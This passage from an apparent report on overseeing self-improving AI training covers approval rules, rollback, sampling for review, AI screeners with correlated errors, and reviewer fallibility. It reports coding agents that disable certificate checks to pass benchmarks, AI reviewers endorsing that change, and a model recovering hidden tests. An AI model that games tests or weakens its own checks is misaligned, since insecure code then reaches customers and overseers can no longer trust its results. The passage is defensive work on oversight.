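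Some of that turnover is noise. A task that an agent solves one time in ten will count as covered in about 57% of such tests, so it can move in or out without any real change. But recorded attempts from tasks with large changes also showed agents stopping too early or using the wrong details. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tracked individual abilities through successive updates to agents' memories and skills. Most of the lost ability occurred in a minority of the update paths. An average over many runs could miss those paths, so a company should check the specific run it plans to use.

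Approval rules should not forbid every loss. Wang and colleagues tried a stricter rule that required a higher average and only small losses relative to the current version. It kept the best candidate in six of sixteen pools, while the original rules kept it in fifteen. The original rules also kept more candidates overall, which makes keeping the best one easier. In a redesigned system, Wang and colleagues used a milder approach, choosing by average score and breaking ties in favor of the version with the fewest losses compared with the starting version. Together with other changes, this produced agents that lost fewer of the original tasks in three of four settings and the same number in the fourth. This kind of compromise is acceptable for ordinary tasks, but refusing to write malicious software should have a fixed limit that a better coding score cannot offset.

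### Approving a range of changes in advance

If a person has to approve every update, a six-hour training round can spend longer waiting than running. Medical regulators have a related problem with AI software that reads scans or monitors patients, because manufacturers want to retrain it as new data arrives. In the United States, a manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. Later updates that follow the plan then don't need a new application. The plan has three parts:

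- a description of the intended changes
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, the retraining, the tests with their pass marks, and how updates reach users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes

The last part addresses the problem of small losses by requiring the manufacturer to consider where a series of acceptable updates could lead. If an update misses a pass mark, the manufacturer can't use it under the plan. Changes to the plan itself generally need fresh review, as do changes outside the plan that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The device must also keep its intended use.

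In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA explicit authority to approve such plans. The agency published final, nonbinding guidance for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

A company could write a similar plan for self-play:

| Event | What happens |
|---|---|
| Another round with the same reward, rules and tests, and all limits met | Training continues without asking |
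| The candidate falls more than 5 points below round 0 on refusals | Training pauses and a person reviews the candidate |
| An engineer wants a new reward or more attempts per task | A person reviews the change before it takes effect |
| An engineer wants to change a limit or a promotion test | A person reviews the plan again |
| The company wants to release a version, or use it for a new purpose | A person reviews the version for that use |

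The comparison is imperfect because the FDA's guidance calls for specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner. Fifty rounds of self-play can change a model in ways nobody listed. Since the company can't describe those changes in advance, its plan has to limit their measured effects, which gives no protection against effects that nobody measures. The plan should therefore expire after a set number of rounds, even if every test passes.

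### Rollback and inherited faults

Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, tested whether later rounds remove a fault that gets through, using coding agents that rewrite their own instructions or tools. The underlying models stayed fixed, so this was not self-play, but each version inherited changes from earlier ones.

The fault concerned secure web connections, where a program normally checks a certificate to confirm that a website is genuine. Without the check, an attacker could impersonate the site. The researchers built a set of practice tasks in which the test servers had untrusted certificates, so the agents could pass only by switching the check off. An agent called Hyperagents soon added a standing instruction to switch it off. It then left the check out in all 30 attempts at ordinary tasks, even though the certificates were valid.

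The researchers then let three contaminated agents keep evolving on different benchmarks. The table shows the number of insecure programs in 30 attempts afterwards.

| Benchmark used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original faulty tasks | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The same tasks with valid certificates | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
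| Tasks designed to penalise this fault | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The valid certificates made no difference because a program without the check works with them, so the agents never lost points for the fault. Only tasks that the researchers designed with knowledge of the fault reduced it. Even then, SICA kept the dangerous instruction in a conditional form, and only Hyperagents removed it.

The researchers planted this fault, and it did not always take hold. They had to rewrite part of the Darwin Gödel Machine's instructions before the attack worked, and several other kinds of fault failed in early tests. But a company could create the same pressure by accident, since internal test servers often use untrusted certificates. A person could at least find the bad instruction in these agents by reading the text, whereas a self-play candidate could encode the same habit in billions of numbers, where nobody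 can read it.

Rollback is more reliable than further training if the company has kept a version from before the fault. Engineers first have to identify that version. If version 50 has the fault, version 0 does not, and the fault persists once it appears, they can test version 25 and then keep halving the remaining range. This takes at most six tests if the company has saved every version. A fault that comes and goes would take more tests.

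Rollback also has to cover the task store and any trained judge, which may have learned to favour the faulty versions' answers. Programs that a faulty coding model wrote for customers remain insecure after the company withdraws the model. Before anything goes wrong, the company therefore needs to start recording which version wrote what.

### Keeping the decision out of the candidate's reach

These checks offer little protection if the candidate can change them. Pu and colleagues warn that a system that can revise its own auditing or rollback procedures could make later oversight ineffective. This could happen without any intent, because a search for changes that win promotion may loosen the tests if doing so leads to more promotions. Models can also reach test material by accident. In early runs, Roesner and Kohno saw the model behind Hyperagents recover hidden tests and reference answers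 from a project's version history, and they then removed that history.

The promotion tests, the scores, the saved versions and the permission to release should be on a system that the candidate can't write to. The company should also record a digital fingerprint of the file it tested and compare it with the fingerprint of the file it puts into use, so that nobody can swap in another version after approval. An engineer may have good reasons to change a test, but doing so changes the training procedure and needs its own approval.

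A reviewer that is separate from the agent can still be wrong. SICA sends every proposed change to a committee of three AI reviewers. When it ran on the model Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed switching off the certificate check everywhere because that improved the benchmark score. In a run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent called its instruction a "security anti-pattern" and proposed softening it, but the committee only asked for simpler guidance, and the instruction stayed.

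Roesner and Kohno then added a reviewer told to veto security problems. It approved the first harmful change because the agent would otherwise fail the tests, and half of the programs written afterwards for ordinary tasks were insecure. It objected to the next proposal, and the resulting programs were all safe. One run is weak evidence of the reviewer's value, but the first approval shows that the reviewer could accept the benchmark score as a reason to give up security. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that ignores the score.

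A person who approves updates can make the same mistake, especially if the screen mainly shows a higher score. The company can prevent some of these mistakes by barring the reviewer from approving any candidate that fails the safety limits, while still allowing them to refuse one that passes. It should also count the refused candidates, because if the system can keep retrying, one may eventually pass by chance.

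## Choosing what reviewers see when they cannot see everything

A reviewer can refuse a candidate only for faults she knows about, and she has time to read very little of what it did. In the 50-round example, she has 4 hours per candidate, enough to read 120 of the round's 80,000 attempts at two minutes each. The company has to choose those 120 and decide whether training continues while she reads them.

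### What a random sample can show

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share *q* of all attempts. If the reviewer reads *n* attempts drawn at random, her chance of seeing it at least once is:

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

With 120 attempts, she has about a 70% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in 1 attempt in 100. If it occurs in 1 in 1,000, the chance is about 11%, even though the round contains around 80 examples. Raising that to 95% would take about 3,000 attempts, or 100 hours, which is half the review time for the whole run. (Labels for a blocking classifier become expensive for the same reason when catastrophes are rare.)

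Her chances improve if the behaviour persists from round to round. On average she would have to read 1,000 attempts to see the 1-in-1,000 behaviour, which would take just over eight rounds, or two days. By then it will have occurred more than 600 times, and the policy may have learned from every occurrence.

Reading 120 attempts and finding nothing is weak evidence that a problem is rare. As a rule of thumb, the upper end of the 95% confidence range for its true rate is 3 divided by the number of attempts read. Here that is 2.5%, or 2,000 attempts a round.

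She also has to spread the sample across tasks, because each task has eight attempts. Suppose a fault appears in every attempt at 1% of tasks. Reading one attempt at each of 120 tasks gives her the same 70% chance of finding it, but reading all eight attempts at 15 tasks lowers the chance to 14%.

Reading faster can help. At 30 seconds an attempt, she gets through 480. Even if she misses half of the faulty ones, she has a 21% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, nearly double her chance if she read slowly and missed nothing. Fast reading suits faults that are easy to recognise, such as a program that deletes its own tests. A subtle error in a long program takes the full two minutes or more to find.

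### Looking where trouble is likely

When reviewers choose attempts at random, each attempt is equally likely to be read, though some are far more suspicious than others. The company could use several methods to pick out the suspicious ones, but each method misses some of them because of how it works.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Common behaviours of any kind, and how common they are | Most rare behaviours |
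| Fixed rules | Every case that matches the rule | Anything nobody thought to list |
| Uncertainty | Cases on which a model hesitates or several models disagree | Confident mistakes |
| Novelty | Attempts unlike earlier ones | Old faults and gradual changes |
| AI screening | Faults that a model can recognise from a description | Faults that the screening model cannot recognise |

Fixed rules are the easiest to understand and test. OpenAI trains its research models without an internet connection and automatically stops a job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). A rule like this requires no judgement about the model's intentions. But a rule that flags commands containing the score file's name will miss a script that reaches the file another way.

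*Escalation* means sending a case to a person because a rule or a model selected it. In *Systematic Literature Reviews With Two Multi-Agentic Systems And Human-In-The-Loop* (2026), several AI agents label each clinical trial "yes", "no" or "maybe" for inclusion in a review. If they disagree, another agent asks them follow-up questions and they try again. A person sees the trials on which they still disagree, those they all label "maybe", and those that other agents find outside the original list. A unanimous "yes" or "no" stands without human review, even if it is wrong.

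The trigger can also depend on how much time reviewers have. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot system that requests human help when a situation is new to it or when it predicts a high risk of failure, with thresholds set from a budget of interventions. In the 50-round example, the company could rank all the attempts by a model's uncertainty about them and send the reviewer the top 120. This guarantees that she can keep up, but the attempts she doesn't see could still be unsafe.

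Selecting attempts for novelty would probably have flagged the Road Runner policy's unusual wait in the corner of the screen. This method works less well in self-play with language models, where the proposer keeps inventing new tasks and most of what looks new is harmless. If the software compares each round only with the one before, a habit that spreads by a few attempts per round never looks new, so the company should also compare attempts with those from round 0.

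An AI model can screen every attempt. Suppose a fault occurs 80 times in a round, and the model catches 90% of the faulty attempts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It then flags 72 faulty attempts and about 800 harmless ones. The reviewer has time to read 120 of these, and about ten will be faulty, whereas a random sample of 120 from the whole round would most likely contain none. The model could also write a critique of each attempt to help her read it.

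Screening models are useful but far from perfect. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested AI judges on whole attempts by agents that operate phone apps. A judge shown up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots was right about success or failure 89.6% of the time. Accuracy was almost the same, 89.3%, when the screenshots were chosen from moments when something happened. Human labellers agreed with one another 88.4% of the time before discussing their differences, so some attempts were hard for people to judge too. Still, a judge with this accuracy would misjudge more than 8,000 of the 80,000 attempts, and it is often harder to recognise that an agent has succeeded by a trick than that it has failed.

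OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automatic steps that come before people respond. They are, in order, probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigating agent and an automated investigation. The company also audits its internal traffic, which is useful because people who see only what a filter passes on cannot see what it missed. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said that it could not yet confidently measure how much misbehaviour a screening system it described in March 2026 missed in open-ended use.

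Another method from OpenAI looks for failures that nobody has listed. A reasoning model reads real conversations for user reactions that suggest the answer did not help. Self-play has no users, so this evidence is unavailable until the model is released.

### Escalation with a guarantee

A company might want more than a plausible screener. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, offer a statistical guarantee for AI judges that compare two answers and pick the better one. The judge decides a case only if its confidence is above a threshold, which the method sets as follows:

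1. People label a few hundred cases. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. The judge gives its own verdict and a confidence for each of these cases.
3. Starting from the strictest threshold, software calculates how often the judge could plausibly disagree with people on the cases it decides. It lowers the threshold for as long as this figure stays within the chosen limit.
4. On new cases, a cheap judge goes first. If its confidence is too low, a stronger judge tries, and if no judge is confident enough, the case stays undecided.

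Models tend to overstate their confidence, so Jung and colleagues measure it indirectly. They show the judge model examples of choices by several annotators, ask it to choose as each would, and use the level of agreement among these simulated annotators as its confidence.

The guarantee takes this form, where α is the tolerated rate of disagreement:

probability that the judge agrees with the human label, given that it decides the case ≥ 1 − α

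The method can miss its agreement target if the 500 labelled cases happen to be misleading, but Jung and colleagues set it so that this happens at most one time in ten. In a test on chatbot conversations with a target of 85% agreement, the judges decided 63% of the cases and agreed with people on 85.8% of those. The method met the target in 91% of 1,000 repetitions. When GPT-4 had to decide every case, it agreed with people on about 78% of them. The judges mostly left the right cases undecided, since people also disagreed more about those cases.

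This is better than choosing a threshold by feel, but it only limits how often the judge disagrees with human labels, which can themselves be wrong. If the labellers and the judge both miss a hidden fault, that counts as agreement. The guarantee is also an average over all the cases the judge decides, so the judge could be wrong about every example of a 1-in-1,000 fault and still easily meet the target.

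The guarantee assumes that the labelled cases resemble the ones the judge will score. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from one group of models and judging answers from another, and the guarantee still held. Self-play is a harder case because training keeps pushing the policy towards whatever scores well, including work the judge wrongly scores as good. The company would have to recalibrate as the policy changes. At two minutes each, 500 new labels would take about 17 hours, more than the review time for four rounds.

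The company would also need a plan for attempts the judges leave undecided. If these made up 37% of a round, the same share as with the chatbot conversations, there would be about 29,000 of them, and human review would take roughly 980 hours. The company could leave them out of training, but then the policy would learn least from the tasks that are hardest to judge.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

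Passing doubtful cases to a second judge helps only if the second judge is right where the first is wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested this with two fast classifiers (Jev and Perplexity's Decider) and three language models from different companies. All five marked essays, chemistry answers, chatbot replies and other work against the same written criteria. The researchers then compared their verdicts with human ones.

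The language models repeated 96.0% of the classifier Jev's most confident errors, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent. For the Decider, the other classifier, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. A rule that escalates uncertain cases would never have escalated these, because the classifiers were confident about them. Sending a classifier's uncertain cases to a language model gained at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even when the researchers used the correct answers to choose the threshold. More expensive language models did no better as the second judge.

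Some of these shared errors may be differences in strictness. On most of the graded scales, Jev and the language models all gave lower marks than people did, possibly because the human markers followed conventions missing from the written criteria. A company would have to fix that in the instructions, since another judge would also be too strict. The classifiers are still attractive as a first stage because the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much.

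*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern on multiple-choice questions. Across 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. That baseline is somewhat low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and two people would also agree more than a third of the time. But tempting answers alone can hardly explain why a model from Google and one from Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

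Models from the same company shared more errors, so using a judge from another company helps somewhat. More accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even across companies, so the problem may not go away as models improve. Kim and colleagues also found that a judge underrates models stronger than itself and overrates weaker ones, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. If a policy overtakes its judge during self-play, the judge could therefore overrate it at first and underrate it later.

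A panel of screening models loses most of its benefit when the models make the same mistakes. If three models each miss 10% of bad attempts and their misses are independent, all three will miss 1 bad attempt in 1,000. But if the second and third models each repeat 90% of the first one's misses, all three will miss between 80 and 90 in 1,000. SICA's committee of three AI reviewers offered about this much protection when it unanimously endorsed switching off the certificate check.

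Checking a judge for contradictions can expose some errors without any human labels. If a judge says a program is safe and also says it is unsafe, one of those answers must be wrong. But *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) points out that this check misses mistakes that models share and make consistently. It is better to add a different kind of check, such as running the program on tests the solver has never seen or having a person read it.

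### Keeping part of the sample random

The screener passes all the confident, shared mistakes, so the reviewer will not see them unless she is assigned some of the attempts it passes. The company could reserve one of her four hours for attempts chosen at random, so that she reads 30 random attempts and 90 flagged ones per round. Reading 30 fewer flagged attempts would make little difference in a round with hundreds of false alarms. Over the whole run she would read 1,500 random attempts, enough for a 78% chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 1,000 attempts throughout the run.

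A random sample of attempts also shows how common a behaviour is. The number of flags is not enough to show this, because it also changes when somebody adjusts the screener. If flags for deleted tests fall from 60 to 20 in the round after an update to the screening model, the policy may be deleting fewer tests or the screener may be missing more of the deletions.

If the screener catches 72 of 80 bad attempts, the other 8 are among roughly 79,000 unflagged ones, and a random sample of 30 would almost never include one. To measure misses this rare, the company has to plant faulty attempts. It could mix 50 attempts with known faults into the screener's input and count how many it flags. If it flags 45, it probably misses between 3% and 22% of faults of that kind. This works only for faults that people can construct, so random reading remains the only check on the rest.

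### Waiting for a reviewer

Reading an attempt takes two minutes, but finding out why it went wrong can take an hour or more. These longer cases arrive unevenly and form a queue. Take one reviewer who is always on duty, cases that arrive at random, and reviews that average an hour but vary widely in length. If the load is the share of her time that the cases take up, the average wait before she starts on a case is:

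wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average review time

When reviewers are busy 80% of the time, a case waits 4 hours for review. When they are busy 95% of the time, it waits 19 hours, and self-play completes three more rounds in the meantime. A manager who fills reviewers' spare time with more cases therefore makes every case wait longer.

The waits would be half as long if every review took exactly an hour, and longer if nobody worked at night. Cases can also arrive in bursts. When the policy learns a trick, the screener may flag 300 examples in a single round, and a reviewer who takes them in order of arrival will spend days on one problem. Software should group similar cases so she can investigate a few and apply the answer to the rest.

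Because waits rise steeply near full load, small reductions in cases can shorten them considerably. Sending 16% fewer cases lowers the load from 95% to 80% and cuts the wait from 19 hours to 4. If two reviewers, each at 80% load, share one list instead of keeping separate lists, the wait falls further, from 4 hours to 1.8.

Candidates rarely wait for review, because they arrive on schedule every six hours. The company can therefore set aside reviewers' time for them, and it should keep urgent cases from taking up that time.

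### Pausing or carrying on

While a case waits for review, the company can pause training until the reviewer answers (*blocking review*), or continue training and roll it back if she finds a problem (*non-blocking review*).

Pausing training for a 4-hour review loses 4 hours every time. If training continues instead and the reviewer rejects one case in twenty, the company discards 4 hours of training one time in twenty, an average of 12 minutes per case. If each rollback also takes 20 hours of cleaning up the task store and retraining the judge, the average loss rises to 1.2 hours per case, still much less than 4. If time is the only concern, pausing is then better only when the reviewer rejects more than about 17% of cases.

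The argument for pausing therefore rests on harm that a rollback cannot undo. The company should stop the run if a flagged attempt suggests that the model has reached real customer data, or if an engineer finds that the policy can write to its score file. Pausing also helps because a reviewer may find it harder to insist on discarding the work after three more rounds of apparently good progress.

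Often the company can hold back the suspicious attempts and train on the others. The 870 or so attempts flagged in the screening example are about 1% of a round, so the company loses little training data by leaving them out until somebody has checked them. This doesn't help if the fault lies in the reward formula or the judge, because the other 99% have the same problem. The company might sensibly let training continue for at most two rounds with a serious case unreviewed and then pause it automatically.

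Frontier model developers have started to argue for blocking review at a higher level. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company had found varying degrees of misalignment in unreleased models, in remarks quoted by the newsletter thezvi. Heath reported that OpenAI had recently paused training of its Astra model for two weeks, longer than the entire 50-round example, and was holding back a larger run while it added safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* also cites a security incident and early evidence that Astra might cross the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack ability. The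 pause shows that a leading company will sometimes stop a valuable run, though OpenAI was responding to serious warning signs, not routinely waiting for a reviewer.

### Counting all the human work

A screener can make human effort look smaller than it is. Luo, Bai and colleagues divide the work of overseeing self-improving robots into *control* (stopping or taking over actions), *learning effort* (demonstrations, corrections and labels) and *assurance* (audits, calibration, approvals and upkeep of the checkers). People may take control less often and still spend more time on oversight overall. UniIntervene's reduction in human control, for example, doesn't count any time people spent building and checking the system that replaced them.

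The 200 reviewer-hours in the 50-round example might change like this after the company introduces a screener for dangerous commands (the figures are invented):

| Kind of work | Example | Hours before | Hours after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Approving or blocking commands | 100 | 20 |
| Teaching | Correcting labels for the judge | 50 | 60 |
| Assurance | Reading random attempts, testing the screener, approving candidates | 50 | 120 |
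| Total | | 200 | 200 |

If the company reported only the first row, it could claim to have cut human intervention by 80%, even though the total has not changed. The work is probably more useful, however. Some actions belong in two rows, as when a reviewer blocks a command and writes a better one for the policy to learn from. The company should count the reviewer's time once and record both purposes.

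Reviewers also need to see what people change between runs. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), nobody changed the model, the surrounding software or the procedure during a run. The paper lists the changes people made between runs, which it calls design work, so readers can see how much of the "self-improvement" depended on people. For example, people gave the second version a memory. After an outage in the robot's perception system, they also decided to count the affected attempts as inconclusive and rechecked all the earlier results under that rule.

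Luo, Bai and colleagues also suggest testing whether a tool will save more work than it takes to set up and maintain before the system changes so much that the tool is out of date. Suppose the company spends 17 hours labelling examples for a screener that saves 3 reviewer-hours and needs 1 hour of upkeep per round. The screener breaks even in the ninth round. If the policy changes fast enough to require new labels every five rounds, the screener saves only 10 hours, after upkeep, for every 17 spent on labelling. It might still be worth having because it finds more faults, but the company shouldn't justify it as a way of saving time.

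### AI-written changes and the people who review them

Reviewers may also have to check the software that runs the training, and AI now writes much of it. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The current share may be higher, since *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) was still citing the May figure in November. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it is a measure of lines of code and not of their quality.

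For a reviewer, though, the number of lines matters. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need a full working day to read eight times as much at the same pace. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they are merged. In a retrospective test, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so this is a valuable extra check, but it would still have let about two thirds of them through.

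OpenAI reports that its research organisation runs 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this measures how long the agents run, not what they achieve. If people read the record of that work ten times as fast as the agents produced it, each person would still spend about two and a half hours a day reading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that people still judge the results and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

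Agents can take over some of the checking. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents in OpenAI's tests succeeded at 79% of training-run checks but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for model-serving software. An agent watching a self-play run overnight would be clearly better than nobody watching, but it should not be the only thing that can stop the run, because about one in five checks goes wrong.

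There is much less published evidence on how much people can review. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (jamesbrandecon, 2026) discusses estimates by the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang that AI increases the number of lines of code more than tenfold but the number of software releases far less. A shortage of reviewers would produce that pattern, but so would a lot of extra code that wasn't worth releasing. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes more direct evidence from a field report on eight research-software projects, which found that much of the work had shifted from writing code to verifying results. An AI company could settle the question for its own staff by recording how long each change waits for a reviewer, how long the reviewer spends on it, and how many changes go in unread.

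## Why human reviewers miss errors in automated systems

A count of unread changes leaves out the ones that somebody read and wrongly approved. Psychologists have studied this kind of mistake for decades, mostly in people who monitor aircraft, factories, luggage scanners and medical images, and have found four main reasons for it. Attention fades during a shift. People who rarely see a bad case tend to miss the few that come. Reviewers accept a machine's output instead of checking for themselves, which is called automation bias. Over months or years, they also lose skills they no longer practise. None of the experiments below had people reviewing self-play, so the numbers don't apply to it directly.

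### Attention that fades during a session

Reviewers watching for a rare event have little to do, so their attention drifts. Approving a stream of requests keeps them busy, but after giving the same answer fifty times, they start to give it out of habit.

Anthropic tested how often people refuse dangerous permission requests in Claude Code. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. At some point in each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% of the time after they had answered 50 or more requests.

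That looks like fading attention, though the testers who got through 50 requests may have been the quickest to click from the start. Even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so tiredness explains only a small part of the failure. The testers also had no code of their own to lose. In self-play, the closest match to these testers is someone who approves commands or reads 120 attempts in a row. A reviewer with four hours and one promotion decision is less likely to answer out of habit.

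People miss more errors when they have other work to do. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people carry out simulated flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges. People often missed the system's failures, particularly if it had been consistently reliable. When monitoring the system was their only task, they caught the failures easily. In a 2010 review of such studies, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that this happens to experts as well as beginners and that simple practice does not prevent it. An engineer who monitors a self-play run while writing code is therefore a poor safeguard.

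### Misses when bad cases are rare

In an artificial baggage-screening task, Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, as reported in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport screeners show the same tendency, and their targets are even rarer. Breast screening in North America finds about three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*. That paper also contrasts this work with older experiments on attention, in which the signal appeared only briefly. A mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, so a radiologist can miss a cancer without looking away at the wrong moment.

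According to the leading explanation, described by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, people who search for rare targets give up sooner and want stronger evidence before they call something a target. They therefore miss more targets but usually raise fewer false alarms. This is partly sensible, since a vague shape in a bag is more likely to be harmless if 99 bags in 100 are. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people who searched for rare or common targets, and attribute the misses mainly to inattention. Both explanations could be right, because someone who expects to find nothing has less reason to concentrate.

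Feedback can make reviewers miss more rare errors. Caruso and colleagues cite a study of road hazards in which people missed more of the rare ones only if they were told after each case whether they had been right. People who are repeatedly told "correct, nothing there" learn to expect nothing. Reviewers might learn the same if their company sends them a confirmation after every good candidate.

These experiments mostly involve a glance of a few seconds at a picture that may contain a familiar object. Someone reviewing self-play reads programs and often doesn't know what the fault will look like. The 30% is therefore only a placeholder, but the arithmetic of rare cases applies whatever the exact figure. Suppose that 1 candidate in 50 is bad, and that reviewers miss 30% of the bad ones and reject 5% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates:

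| | Bad candidates | Good candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected | 14 | 49 |
| Approved | 6 | 931 |
| Total | 20 | 980 |

Only 14 of the 63 rejections (22%) are correct. The reviewers are still useful, because they have cut the share of bad candidates from 2% to 0.6%. But the engineers waiting for a decision mostly see objections that are wrong, and they will probably complain.

Suppose the reviewers start demanding stronger evidence before they reject a candidate. They now reject only 1% of good candidates but miss 60% of bad ones. About 45% of their rejections are correct, twice the previous share, but twice as many bad candidates get through. A company that grades reviewers by the share of their rejections that are correct therefore gives them an incentive to let more bad candidates through.

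### Following the machine

Automation bias takes two forms. People fail to act because the machine raised no alarm, or they follow its recommendation even though other evidence contradicts it. In both cases, checking feels like wasted effort because the machine is usually right.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed both forms in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. Some participants had only gauges, which were always right, while others also had a computer that monitored the gauges and was right most of the time. Participants with the computer responded to 59% of the problems it failed to report, while those without it responded to 97% of the same problems. When the computer recommended something wrong, participants followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges showed the correct reading. The participants were students, but professional pilots did little better. The World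 Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes simulator studies in which pilots had an error rate of around 55% even though they could have checked the information themselves.

This failure applies to reviewing updates more directly than the others do, because companies will want to show reviewers an AI screener's verdict. A verdict of "no problem found" will nearly always be right, because most attempts are fine. But a reviewer who would have spotted a fault alone may pass it after seeing that verdict. In the 50-round example, the reviewer reads 30 random attempts per round to find what the screener missed. If she knows that the screener passed them, she may read them less carefully, which defeats the purpose of the sample. For this sample, the screen's designers should hide the verdicts until she has decided.

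### Skills that fade without practice

Automation takes over the routine work, and a person stays on to monitor the system and take control when it fails. But "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983) notes that manual skills deteriorate when people don't use them. An experienced operator in an industrial plant can move a process to a new level smoothly, with as few adjustments as possible, while an inexperienced one overshoots in both directions. An operator who has only watched for years may perform like the inexperienced one, and will have to take over when something has already gone wrong.

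A study of Polish doctors suggests that people can quickly become worse at spotting problems unaided after they start working with an AI system. The doctors perform colonoscopies, in which they look for growths that may become cancerous, and all of them had performed more than 2,000. Their four centres introduced an AI system that points out suspicious spots during the examination, but doctors still carried out some examinations without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* (2025), compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the introduction with those from the three months after. Doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after it.

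That is a large drop for a few months. But the two periods involved different patients, and something else at the centres may have changed, so the study doesn't prove that the AI caused the drop.

A reviewer who used to write software but now has an AI write most of it may, after a year or two, be slower to notice that a program only appears to solve its task. This loss of skill comes from the rest of her job, since a self-play run of twelve and a half days is too short for her skills to decay much.

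### The 2018 Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

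| Seconds before impact | What the system did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead and classified her as a vehicle | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognised an emergency and held back its braking for one second | Was about to look up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and began a plan to slow down gradually | Had her eyes on the road |
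| 0.02 | Handed over control | Started to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Each time the system reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was crossing the road. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. They had built in the one-second delay because they worried that the car would brake violently for false alarms. During that second, the system gave the operator no warning. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if that could prevent the crash altogether, not if it would just make the crash less severe.

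The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put it, once for 26.5 seconds straight. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The NTSB calls such prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. Complacency does not fully explain it, since the show was already playing when she set off and her attention did not just drift. But she had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the risk had probably come to seem small.

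Uber had removed most of the other protections. Until about five months before the crash, each car had carried two operators. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, Volvo's braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and reduced the impact to less than 10 mph in the other three. Uber had cameras pointing at its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the footage. They usually checked it after someone had reported a colleague, and they found 18 operators breaking the phone rule in less than a year.

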